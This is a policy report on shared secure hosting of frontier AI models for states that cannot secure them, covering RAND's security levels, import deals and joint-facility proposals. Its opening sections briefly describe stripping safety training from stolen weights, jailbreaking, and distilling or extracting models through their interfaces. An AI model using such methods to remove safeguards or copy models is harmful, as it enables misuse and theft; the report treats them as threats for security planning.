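# Shared secure hosting of frontier AI models for states that cannot secure them

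## What hosting a frontier model for another state involves

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A small number of companies train such models, nearly all of them based in the United States or China, and most other states can only use what those companies offer. Under proposals for shared secure hosting, one party, the host, keeps the model in a well-defended facility and runs it there. Other states send it questions over a network or from a controlled terminal and receive answers. The host could be an allied government, a group of states, an international body or the company that trained the model. All the proposals are motivated by concern about theft, because a model is a very large file and the best intelligence services are good at stealing files.

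### The weights, and what a thief can do with them

The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Training involves running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model performs well. This is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Inference, or running the finished model to get an answer, cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is about three quarters of a word). Fine-tuning, which costs an amount between the two, is a shorter round of further training that changes the weights a little to suit the model to a task, a language or a policy.

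A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only chips for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them.

The owner also cannot get a stolen copy back, because it sits on a machine the owner does not control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A thief may keep the copy to himself, which limits the spread but also means that the owner may never learn of the theft. RAND counts one certain case and one arguable case in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French developer Mistral in 2024.

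Someone who steals a model's weights can also get rid of its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, which a thief would not run. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and more training can remove them. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, reported in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that his group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not a very capable model, so the experiment is better evidence of what removal costs than of the harm that follows. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

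With hosted access, the model's weights stay in the host's facility. The user sends a question there, the machines that hold the weights compute an answer, and only the answer is sent back. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes closed models from open ones by whether outsiders can reach them only through a controlled interface, such as a chat product or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. Under his definition, a developer does not release the model but lets others interact with it at arm's length, restricts what they may use it for, and stops them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The depth of access can vary from only asking questions to seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible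 next word or having the host fine-tune a private version.

A model's answers reveal some of the model itself. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model includes distillation, in which an attacker trains a second model on the outputs of the first, and extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs weights from carefully chosen queries. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that researchers recovered parts of an OpenAI model through its public interface alone, and that OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled an OpenAI model.

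### RAND's five security levels

Nearly everyone in this debate measures protection on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources, and defined a security level (SL) as what a system needs to stop the matching class. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions of the attackers with their sizes.

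| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
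| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines a system at SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart most attacks of that class. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do the same against SL5-class attacks. A top state can mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones.

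The defences become more intrusive at higher security levels. At SL3, a developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights and puts two independent layers of security around them. SL4 requires four layers. SL5 requires eight and keeps the weights on a network isolated from the outside except for strictly limited connections. One of the more promising defences is simply a physical cap on how fast data can leave the network. Frontier weights run to terabytes while written answers are tiny, so a cap slows a thief far more than it slows a user. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and about three months at one megabit per second. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps, and some held that they are ineffective and harm legitimate use.

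They disagreed more about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. SL1 and SL2 have near-consensus support, but SL4 and SL5 are better read as informed proposals that no one has yet tried against the attackers they are meant to stop.

### Where developers and data centres stand

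Published assessments of the AI companies' security are guesses by people close to the work. In February 2024 Ladish put most of the companies between SL2 and SL3. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force gave her own estimate that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The task force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The newest estimate is from the mid-2026 newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. The essay credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. According to the essay, Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it enforces those limits in its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

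Taken at face value, the three estimates amount to about half a level of progress in a little over two years. They are too imprecise to rely on heavily, and the companies have done little to make them more precise. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a survey of company claims, Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, while OpenAI did not say which attackers it thought it could stop. None of these sources places a developer at a level that would stop a capable state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a simpler lapse in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model by an ordinary route, a contractor's access. This was unauthorised use of the model, not theft of its weights.

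Ordinary data centres offer even less reassurance, because the standards that govern them were written to protect other assets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used security standards and found that none was designed for AI training. They do not treat weights as a distinct asset, and they give too little protection to checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, each of which is a portable copy of the model. Outside classified settings, they seldom require shielding against attackers who read a machine's electromagnetic emissions. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, followed with the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that important defences against advanced states remain underfunded.

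### Why SL5 is out of reach for most states

In 2024 RAND concluded that no one could yet achieve SL5, that some of the measures might take five years to develop, and that defending an internet-connected model against the most capable states was not feasible. In August 2026 it published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 sites that only run finished models, and said that builders could start today with proven technology. The two conclusions are compatible because the 2026 design leaves out training and research and accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because of these limits, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. It is still only a design, and RAND proposes detailed engineering and a prototype as the next step.

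The fullest account of the other requirements is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which the SL5 Task Force published in March. The draft is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on the measures that take longest to arrange. The buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with radio shielding and double-doored entries. The chips need features that current products lack. Chip makers take years to develop these, so a buyer has to influence the design early, which is hard for a state that buys few chips.

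Staff may be the tighter limit, because a state that lacks people with the necessary skills and experience cannot simply hire them. Thiergart and colleagues want five tiers of vetting, interviews with the candidate and with referees for the upper tiers, and two people present for any critical operation on the weights. They doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without a government's help. RAND wants a security team that has dealt with foreign intelligence services and can find unknown software flaws by itself, and it expects that reaching SL5 will require help from "the national security community".

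There is little public information on what SL5 costs. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said his estimate was not well calibrated. Attackers' budgets give a better sense of scale. RAND allows $1 billion for a single top-priority operation, more than the $400 million to $800 million that North Korea allegedly spends on all its cyber operations. Most states probably could not build and staff an SL5 site alone, though this is inferred from the list of requirements, since no one has compared a costed design with national budgets. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's scale, thinks that even the United States needs a dedicated national programme to reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lays out that programme across hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Whether several states could share the cost of one site is a separate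 question.

Thiergart and colleagues design their SL5 network for developing, training and internally using a model, with no connection to outside networks. A host that serves other states, however, has to let questions in and answers out. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that no one had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract its weights. The inference sites in RAND's 2026 design use one-way data links to reduce this risk, but the links bring the limits already described.

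### The possible arrangements

RAND distinguishes a public API from on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. Several other arrangements are possible, and they differ in where the weights are stored, who holds the keys, and who can switch the model off.

A careful host encrypts the weights and decrypts them only inside the chips that run the model. Whoever holds the decryption keys decides which machines can load the model, and can require attestation from a chip, a signed statement of the software it is running, before releasing a key. A state may therefore have the weights stored on its own territory but be unable to use them unless the key holder releases a key.

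| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | Who holds the keys | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial API | In data centres of the developer or its cloud provider | The developer, sometimes with its cloud provider | The developer, the cloud provider, or a government with authority over either |
| Ally's facility | At a defended site on the ally's territory | The ally's government, the developer, or both | The ally and, if it holds keys, the developer |
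| Joint facility | At a site that several states govern together | Whoever the founding agreement names; members could each hold part of a key | Whoever the agreement names, and in practice the state on whose soil the site stands |
| In-country deployment | Inside the user state | The developer or a licensed operator | The developer or operator, by withholding keys; the user state, by closing the site |
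| Licensed copy | On the user state's own machines | The user state | The user state; the licensor has only legal remedies and can stop sending updates |
| Open-weight download | On any machine whose owner has downloaded them | No one, since the file needs no key | Each owner, for his own copy only |

The entries describe the usual form of each arrangement, but contracts can change them. If an ally left all the keys with the developer, its facility would differ from a commercial API mainly in its physical security. The last column depends on law as much as on engineering. A government may prevent a developer from serving a foreign customer it wants to keep. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models.

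### Two kinds of client

Most of the debate concerns a state that wants to use someone else's model. Such a user state never owned the weights and has no copy to lose. It risks exposing its questions, which may contain medical records or military plans, because the host's machines have to process them. It also risks losing a service it depends on.

A small developer with a strong model of its own, such as a national laboratory or a start-up in a middle power (a state with real economic or technical weight but no frontier developer), already has the weights but lacks a safe place to keep them. Because the weights are its property, it has to worry about theft by the host as well as by outsiders, and it will want to hold the keys itself. It will also need direct access to the weights, not just the model's answers, so that it can continue fine-tuning and examining the model. Under the rules that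 Thiergart and colleagues propose, this work would have to happen inside the most isolated part of the site, with code that the operators have tested and signed beforehand.

Moving the finished weights to a secure facility does not solve the small developer's problem either. If it trained the model in an ordinary data centre, checkpoints may remain there, and RAND warns that one less secure copy is enough to defeat the other defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a spy can also learn the techniques behind a model from code, documents, conversations and staff, without going near the facility.

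## The case for buying access from an ally's secure facilities

A state that cannot guard a frontier model can still buy the model's answers, as many firms and consumers outside the United States already do through ordinary subscriptions. Some analysts want governments to adopt this approach as policy. The weights would stay with an American developer, in facilities that the developer secures, and the importing state would use its money and diplomacy to maintain access. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, sets out the plan most fully in *Import Imperatives*. He argues mainly from economic competition and defence, and later cites the theft of weights as one of the reasons developers ration access.

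### Why a state would import

Leicht starts from the claim that a middle power needs the best models, because good ones may not be enough. Firms compete with foreign rivals that also use AI, and he expects small differences between models to decide who wins, as microseconds already do in high-frequency trading. He expects government offices to face large numbers of AI-written regulatory filings and legal challenges, and to fall behind if their own tools are weaker. He also expects attackers to have models close to the frontier, whether stolen, jailbroken (tricked out of their safeguards) or downloaded, which would leave a country with weaker models more vulnerable. Leicht thinks some of this is likely enough that a responsible government should not assume otherwise, though he does not claim that all of it will happen.

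It is unclear how much harm a lag of a few months would do. In a later interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht granted that a short lead in research may matter little when a new product takes two years to leave the production line anyway, and agreed that the economic effects would not be catastrophic in the near term. He worries more that a country will stay behind while the United States improves faster and faster, until that country has too little bargaining power to refuse anything. The case is easier to make for cyber defence, where a model that finds software flaws is most useful to whoever has it first. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, describes the line between uses that need the frontier and uses for which "good enough" AI will do as critical and often unresolved.

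Leicht thinks middle powers are very unlikely to build such models themselves. They have less capital, energy, talent and chips than the United States or China, and their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney reaches the same conclusion about Australia. It notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI, but none has a model that matches the leading American or Chinese ones. It also cites a forecast that training a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Australia could afford $1 billion, but Leicht later estimated that a whole programme for a coalition of middle powers would cost $500 billion over four years.

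Leicht is even more critical of national champions, the local developers whose models trail the frontier. A government that has put a few hundred million into one will be tempted to wait another year whenever something goes wrong, and to push its own offices and firms to use the weaker product. He says French civil servants begin every meeting by spending five minutes trying to log into a French substitute for Zoom, then give up and phone instead. Leicht would still keep a developer such as France's Mistral in business as a shared European fallback, as long as it does not distort the rest of the strategy.

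### What an import agreement would have to cover

Leicht finds ordinary API access inadequate too. Young companies set the terms and keep changing their prices and range of models. A foreign customer can seldom enforce the conditions of access or negotiate how the company treats sensitive data. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with the major developers. Under these agreements, a developer would supply the government directly and accept guarantees that apply to all its contracts with local firms. He thinks the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal came closest to this before it stalled.

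Leicht sorts the risks by severity, because a remedy for one may not help with another. The mildest is that the seller raises prices or quietly offers a worse model, which a state can handle by keeping its software able to switch between suppliers. A more serious risk is that the seller cuts back supply, either to push prices up or because it wants the chips for a training run or for customers at home. Nobody can stockpile AI answers as they stockpile oil, so the importer needs suppliers in several places, and even then a seller can claim a shortage that no contract covers. The worst case is a complete cut-off. Leicht thinks a state can only soften the effects, with a small, highly secure site of its own for national-security work and an allied fallback model for the rest. He says a state that ran its whole economy on home-built models to avoid a cut-off would have run out of money by the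 time one came.

### Why access is becoming scarcer

Until spring 2026, anyone who could pay could use nearly any leading model. In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it only to selected companies through Project Glasswing. OpenAI then limited the release of its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through its Daybreak programme. In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht treats the two launches as early signs of a lasting shortage with three causes.

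Security is one reason for developers to limit access to their models. A developer with a dangerous model has good reason to give it to defenders first and to the public months later. Developers also have reason to worry about theft, since weights in a poorly guarded foreign data centre are an easy target, and Leicht notes that many countries have not begun to think about securing their data centres. He considers distillation the more pressing problem. Developers six to nine months behind the frontier appear to owe part of their success to it, and a leader cannot earn back its research costs if its advantage lasts only that long. He expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower default access, which would also affect honest foreign customers.

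The shortage of computing capacity matters as much. Microsoft could sell software to everyone because another copy cost almost nothing, but every additional user of a frontier model occupies chips that somebody else wants. Falling prices do not solve this, because they make today's abilities cheap next year while the newest models have grown more expensive to run. Rents give an idea of how tight the market is. *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX, a rival that makes the Grok models, $1.25 billion a month for about 300 megawatts of computing. That is about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, a price the post describes as unlikely to last.

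The last cause is the US government, which Leicht expects to use its power for other ends once officials decide who may use a model. An intelligence agency might want to exploit the flaws that a new model finds before anyone patches them. The Trump administration also tends to link unrelated issues in negotiations, so a dispute about food standards can hold up a technology agreement. The June 2026 directive, issued a few weeks after Leicht wrote this, looks like early support for his view, although Washington has since lifted the directive's controls.

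If all three causes persist, Leicht expects each new model to be released in stages. American security agencies would get it first, then trusted defenders, then firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else might only ever use it through a chatbot or some other limited product. By the time the last group had full use of a model, the staged release of its successor would already have begun.

### Trading power and sites for access

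Scarcity weakens a plan that rests on buying access. A customer normally has some leverage because the seller wants the sale, but a developer without enough chips to serve all its customers has less need of any one of them. Leicht writes that a country cannot count on its role as an "interested buyer" to secure access, and he proposes that it also sell data-centre capacity. Developers are short of it, and a country with electricity and quick permits can offer it. He calls this exchange compute-for-access.

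1. The state offers a developer, or one of the large cloud companies, good terms for a data centre, such as subsidised electricity or a reserved supply of it.
2. The company pays for the building and runs its models there. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that about a gigawatt, ready within one to two years, would be a strong offer.
3. In return the company promises in writing that the state's market will get the same models as the American market.
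4. If the company breaks its promise, the state can cut the power and leave it with a useless building. If Washington orders the company to break it, the company has money at stake and a reason to lobby for an exemption.

A host's speed matters more here than its subsidies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's building plans and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, so a host that offers only cash is offering something developers can get elsewhere. A foreign site also spreads a developer's political risk. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends the same exchange and specifies that the data centres be secure. It adds that capacity abroad would give an AI company more bargaining power against its own government.

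Leicht would sign with the developers rather than the US government, because Washington can reopen a deal over any unrelated dispute. He cites the Technology Prosperity Deal, into which American negotiators brought food standards in December 2025. But developers can be unreliable too. In the same episode, OpenAI backed away from its part of the British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. It has also partly withdrawn from a similar project in Norway, which Microsoft has taken over. A developer that has not started building can leave with little loss, so the threat in the fourth step only works once the facility is built.

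No country has yet signed a deal of this kind, as Leicht acknowledges. The nearest precedent is the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, describes the Emirates as bargaining from strength and using its capital and energy to win access to advanced models. But Leicht says the Emirates struggled even to get permission to import the chips and were in no position to ask for much more. If he is right, other states can learn little from the example about what they would get in exchange for a gigawatt.

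As written, the promise covers only models on general sale in the United States, so it would not have helped anyone during the June 2026 directive, when, Leicht says, no market had access to Fable, one of the two models concerned. It also does not cover restricted models such as Mythos. For those, he thinks that computing capacity gives an ally only a small advantage, and that the ally's firms and agencies would have to meet security standards, probably written in Washington, covering their computer systems, their general security and their ties to China. The interviewer mentioned a report in *Wired* that the directive came about partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having Chinese links. A state that wants the most sensitive models therefore has to become harder to spy on, even if it never holds any weights.

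States without spare electricity need something else to trade. Chatham House advises them to find one or two parts of the AI supply chain where they are already strong, protect their firms there from foreign takeover, and trade what those firms make for guaranteed long-term access. Its example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. For Australia, the United States Studies Centre suggests investing in critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data. Forethought suggests that governments buy large stakes in the AI companies once they go public and keep open a credible option of turning to China, which it admits is far outside what allied governments would now consider. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, replies to Leicht that allies should pool their supply-chain strengths and use them to bargain together before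 trying to build their own model.

This kind of leverage may not last. The Stanford workshop memo warns that a state may be able to threaten a supplier only once, because the supplier will then look for other sources, and is pessimistic about countries that have nothing Washington wants. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht finds that many governments now buying chips and planning data centres are not on track to turn them into leverage. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had expected to have another year to arrange such deals. He still prefers them to building, but would change his mind if the United States blocked them.

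### How allied access worked in 2026

In 2026, allies got access through the developers' own programmes, on terms set by the developers or the White House. According to Leicht, the first Glasswing partners were a limited group of US-based corporations. Anthropic later planned to extend the programme to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI sorts users of GPT-5.5-Cyber into levels by who they are and what they want to do, and the EU gained access to that model.

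Australia waited two months for the restricted Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, evaluated Mythos in April, the month it was announced. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the institute has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Permission to test a model is much narrower than permission to use it across a country's banks and power stations. Still, Britain got early access because developers found its testers useful, and its data centres seem to have played no part.

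After the directive, the United States Studies Centre reported that the White House was also controlling access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with a small number of approved American organisations getting it first. Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of trusted countries that would get future models, and leaders discussed it on the sidelines of the G7 summit. The centre wants Australia to ask for the same priority or, failing that, for a system in which security agencies and vetted defenders get the strongest models. It also wants independent experts, including those at the allies' safety institutes, to check any claim that a model is too dangerous to share.

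On 12 November 2026, the AI and digital ministers of two likely customers for such arrangements, the United Kingdom and Norway, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) in Oslo. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) described it as a plan to explore joint work on computing infrastructure and model safety testing, but the wording is looser than that suggests. The ministers "committed to explore" collaboration in several "potential areas". They will look at working together on computing infrastructure to enable "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads". This could one day include running a frontier model for government use, but the text does not mention model weights, name a developer or promise either country access to a model.

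On testing, Britain's AISI and its counterpart AI Norway will share good practice and exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. Joint testing appears only in the statement's passage on defence, where the two countries' military AI bodies are to identify opportunities to develop, test and adopt AI tools together. The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and all cooperation is subject to available resources. Norway's government told the press that the two sides aim to follow it with a memorandum of understanding specifying the work.

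The United States has also been signing agreements with allies. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*, citing the Turkish news agency Anadolu, lists Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom among the signatories of a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure and to set up working groups, including one on AI deployment. The reported terms do not include access to frontier models.

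## The case for one joint facility that includes the leading AI powers

A state that buys access from an American developer can negotiate price and supply, but it does not help build or guard the model. Some analysts propose making other states part-owners instead. Governments and companies would pool money, chips and staff in one project, train the frontier model together, and keep its weights in the project's own facility. Supporters usually call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern.

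### One name, many plans

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the name, and found that people mean quite different things by it. Some want a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial developers, or more computing capacity for Europe. Others want an international institute that tests models, or a joint project to build frontier models.

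In Europe, "CERN for AI" mostly refers to computing capacity and research. *CERN for AI*, a page by CLAIRE, a European association of AI researchers, says the group called for publicly owned AI infrastructure in 2018. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* describes how the European Commission later applied the comparison to four computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips, open to all companies. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* objects that CERN rests on a binding treaty between governments and that the Commission's initiatives include nothing similar. It also reports that the Commission's own scientific advisers recommended a different version, a facility where academics could use AI in their research.

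Other proposals are for a laboratory that studies the risks of AI. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* draws on CERN to argue for an international one. Chatham House points out that such a laboratory would need privileged, structured access to the companies' models. It would therefore be another user of hosted weights and would have no weights of its own to protect.

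Two European-led plans aim to build strong general-purpose models. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* budgets €30–35 billion over three years for trustworthy models, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models without the United States or China. Far fewer plans include at least one of those two countries and have a joint body hold the model weights.

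### Precedents from 1946 and 2023

These plans have a precedent in nuclear policy. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, released a report drafted by a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Nations could operate only the less dangerous reactors, under licence. The panel rejected the option of leaving the plants under national control and sending inspectors, because it thought inspectors could not reliably police a dangerous industry run by rival states.

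Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, wanting the United States to give up its bombs first. By the end of the year, the negotiations had effectively failed.

Two proposals from 2023 applied the idea to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international public-private partnership that would give underserved societies access to advanced models. The other proposal is for MAGIC, the Multilateral AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) According to the summary in *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, MAGIC would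 be the only advanced AI facility in the world, and the law would forbid anyone else to do high-risk research. This plan is almost the same as the 1946 scheme and needs the same agreement among great powers.

### Belfield's allied partnership

The most detailed plan has a narrower membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The allies would include Britain, some EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable. For this reason, he thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison than CERN. The United States leads that programme, allies share the cost, and a partner's contribution determines how much technology it gets and how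 soon. He adds that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

Belfield argues for pooling because of the cost. He calculated that if the trends of 2024 continued, a training run around 2030 could need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposes building up to that scale in five phases.

1. The members agree on funding, partners and a site. Other buyers have already ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership commits in advance to buying the next one.
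2. The partnership builds a cluster with those chips and trains a frontier model as a pilot, with safety tests throughout and enough security to resist state spies. Members get access to the model.
3. If the pilot goes well, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and another model.
4. The remaining private and national projects join. No law bans them from training on their own, but chip makers sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else.
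5. The partnership negotiates with adversaries, and offers to let them monitor and verify its work as states do under arms-control treaties.

Belfield suggests two ways to share the trained model and does not choose between them. One is central access, in which the partnership keeps the weights and members query the model through its API. This leaves the fewest places to defend, and the partnership can watch for misuse and stop it. But members' queries would go to a cluster that Belfield would put in the United States, protected by American security agencies. A member would depend on the host almost as much as a commercial customer does, and its main extra protection would be the founding agreement.

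The alternative is to send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state, which fine-tunes the model for local needs and serves it to local users. Users get answers faster, and their questions can stay in the country. It would also be harder to cut a member off, because the partnership could withhold the next model but would have trouble recalling the current one. But every licensed site has to be as secure as the original, and RAND's warning about the one poorly guarded copy applies to each of them. The states that most need shared hosting are therefore the least likely to qualify for a licence.

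Belfield compares the transfer to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under international inspection. An AI inspectorate would check that licensees did not copy the weights or fine-tune dangerous abilities into them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a file leaves the original in place. AI inspectors would have to rely on evidence from the machines themselves.

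### Brundage's single project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, sketches a civilian project that he hopes every country would eventually join. He offers it as one scenario to discuss and says he is not sure it is the right plan. Members would work together on security and safety before merging frontier development, because he expects that whatever a poorly protected project produced would be stolen.

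The members would first design and build chips and data centres that meet RAND's SL5. Brundage would count this as a success if nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. The companies would then test one another's models for dangerous flaws, pool their safety research and agree on the conditions for going further. They would combine computing power and engineers to train systems well beyond human ability only after these steps. Finally, they would distribute the benefits. The strongest model would stay in the facility, and outsiders could use it remotely, perhaps up to a limit. Weaker versions could go to secure data centres abroad or, where that was safe enough, be released for anyone to download.

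Brundage thinks the project could start small. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. He wants the United States to lead from the start, with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the countries that supply chip-making technology joining early. He thinks the project's members cannot put off the question of China for long.

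Both men argue that a merged project would have less reason to race and could afford better security, and that states would have a legitimate claim on a model they helped build. Belfield scores his partnership against a corporate project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The scores are his own judgement, and he says the field has no consensus on them.

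### Whether a merger would slow the race

Brundage observes that several companies have similar abilities, so none can pause for long without falling behind. A project far ahead of everyone else could spend months on a safety problem, and a small rival that cut corners still would not catch up. This seems right for a project with such a lead, but neither plan starts with one. In the first three phases of Belfield's plan, the partnership trains its own model while the companies keep training theirs, which adds a competitor. The rivalry among the members ends only when the partnership gets control of the newest chips. Belfield calls that a major intervention in the market and a further concentration of power, from perhaps four frontier projects to one.

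Brundage also expects pooling to make capabilities advance faster, because each company has much less than half of the relevant computing power and appears to know some tricks that the others do not. The members would have to use their lead to proceed carefully, but a government that had spent hundreds of billions might prefer to use that lead for something else.

China is the harder case. Belfield's partnership would restrict China's access to chips to keep it away from the frontier, and he accepts that China could feel threatened. He argues that a joint project would still alarm China less than an American one, because a president could hardly prepare a surprise attack in secret if a dozen allies and companies had to know about it. Redacted versions of the records that partners exchange could also reassure outsiders. The argument is plausible as far as surprise attacks are concerned, but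 it doesn't give China a reason to stop its own programme.

Brundage thinks China might join if the security work goes well and the project is open about that work. If China stays out, he would limit what each staff member knows so that one leak could not reveal everything. He admits these limits might prevent outsiders from trusting the project, and that he has not solved the problem of competition between the United States and China.

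### Whether a joint project could be more secure

A shared project could pay for guards, vetting and special buildings that few states could afford alone. But if Epoch AI is right about Anthropic's finances, American companies may not be short of money, which would also weaken Belfield's case for sharing the cost of the clusters. The companies need a government's help with vetting and counter-espionage more than they need money. Belfield adds that they are unlikely to impose intrusive security on their own staff unless the government requires their competitors to do the same. A national project would solve both problems without any allies, which helps explain why he ranks it higher on security than a joint one.

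Each additional partner also brings more people whom a spy could recruit. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, to the Soviet Union. Several other spies on the project were American. Belfield notes that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence and military technology with close allies. He would have American agencies run the partnership's security, which would address much of the American worry by taking control away from the other partners.

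Joint development is also harder to protect than joint hosting. RAND's 2026 design for SL5 sites leaves out training and research, which a joint laboratory would have to include. Belfield says high security would mean that researchers work in windowless rooms, answer questions about their finances and sex lives, and cannot bring in their own devices. He expects this to hurt recruitment and slow the work. A single facility would also be the most valuable target, so it is unclear whether one site would be safer than several.

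States could share a secure site without merging their AI development. Brundage mentions a joint venture in which companies share government-provided power and physical security but use separate chips. He intends it as an early step for the companies in his project. A similar site could serve a small developer that wants to keep its own keys, and it would require far less agreement than a merger. But it would not provide a model to a state that has none.

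### Whether members would have a fair claim

Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and it spreads the benefits broadly. Several elected governments can claim this more convincingly than one government or a company. But he expects the United States to keep the best access for itself and to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could complain or withdraw. He thinks formal voting risks deadlock, or the United States being outvoted and refusing to accept the result.

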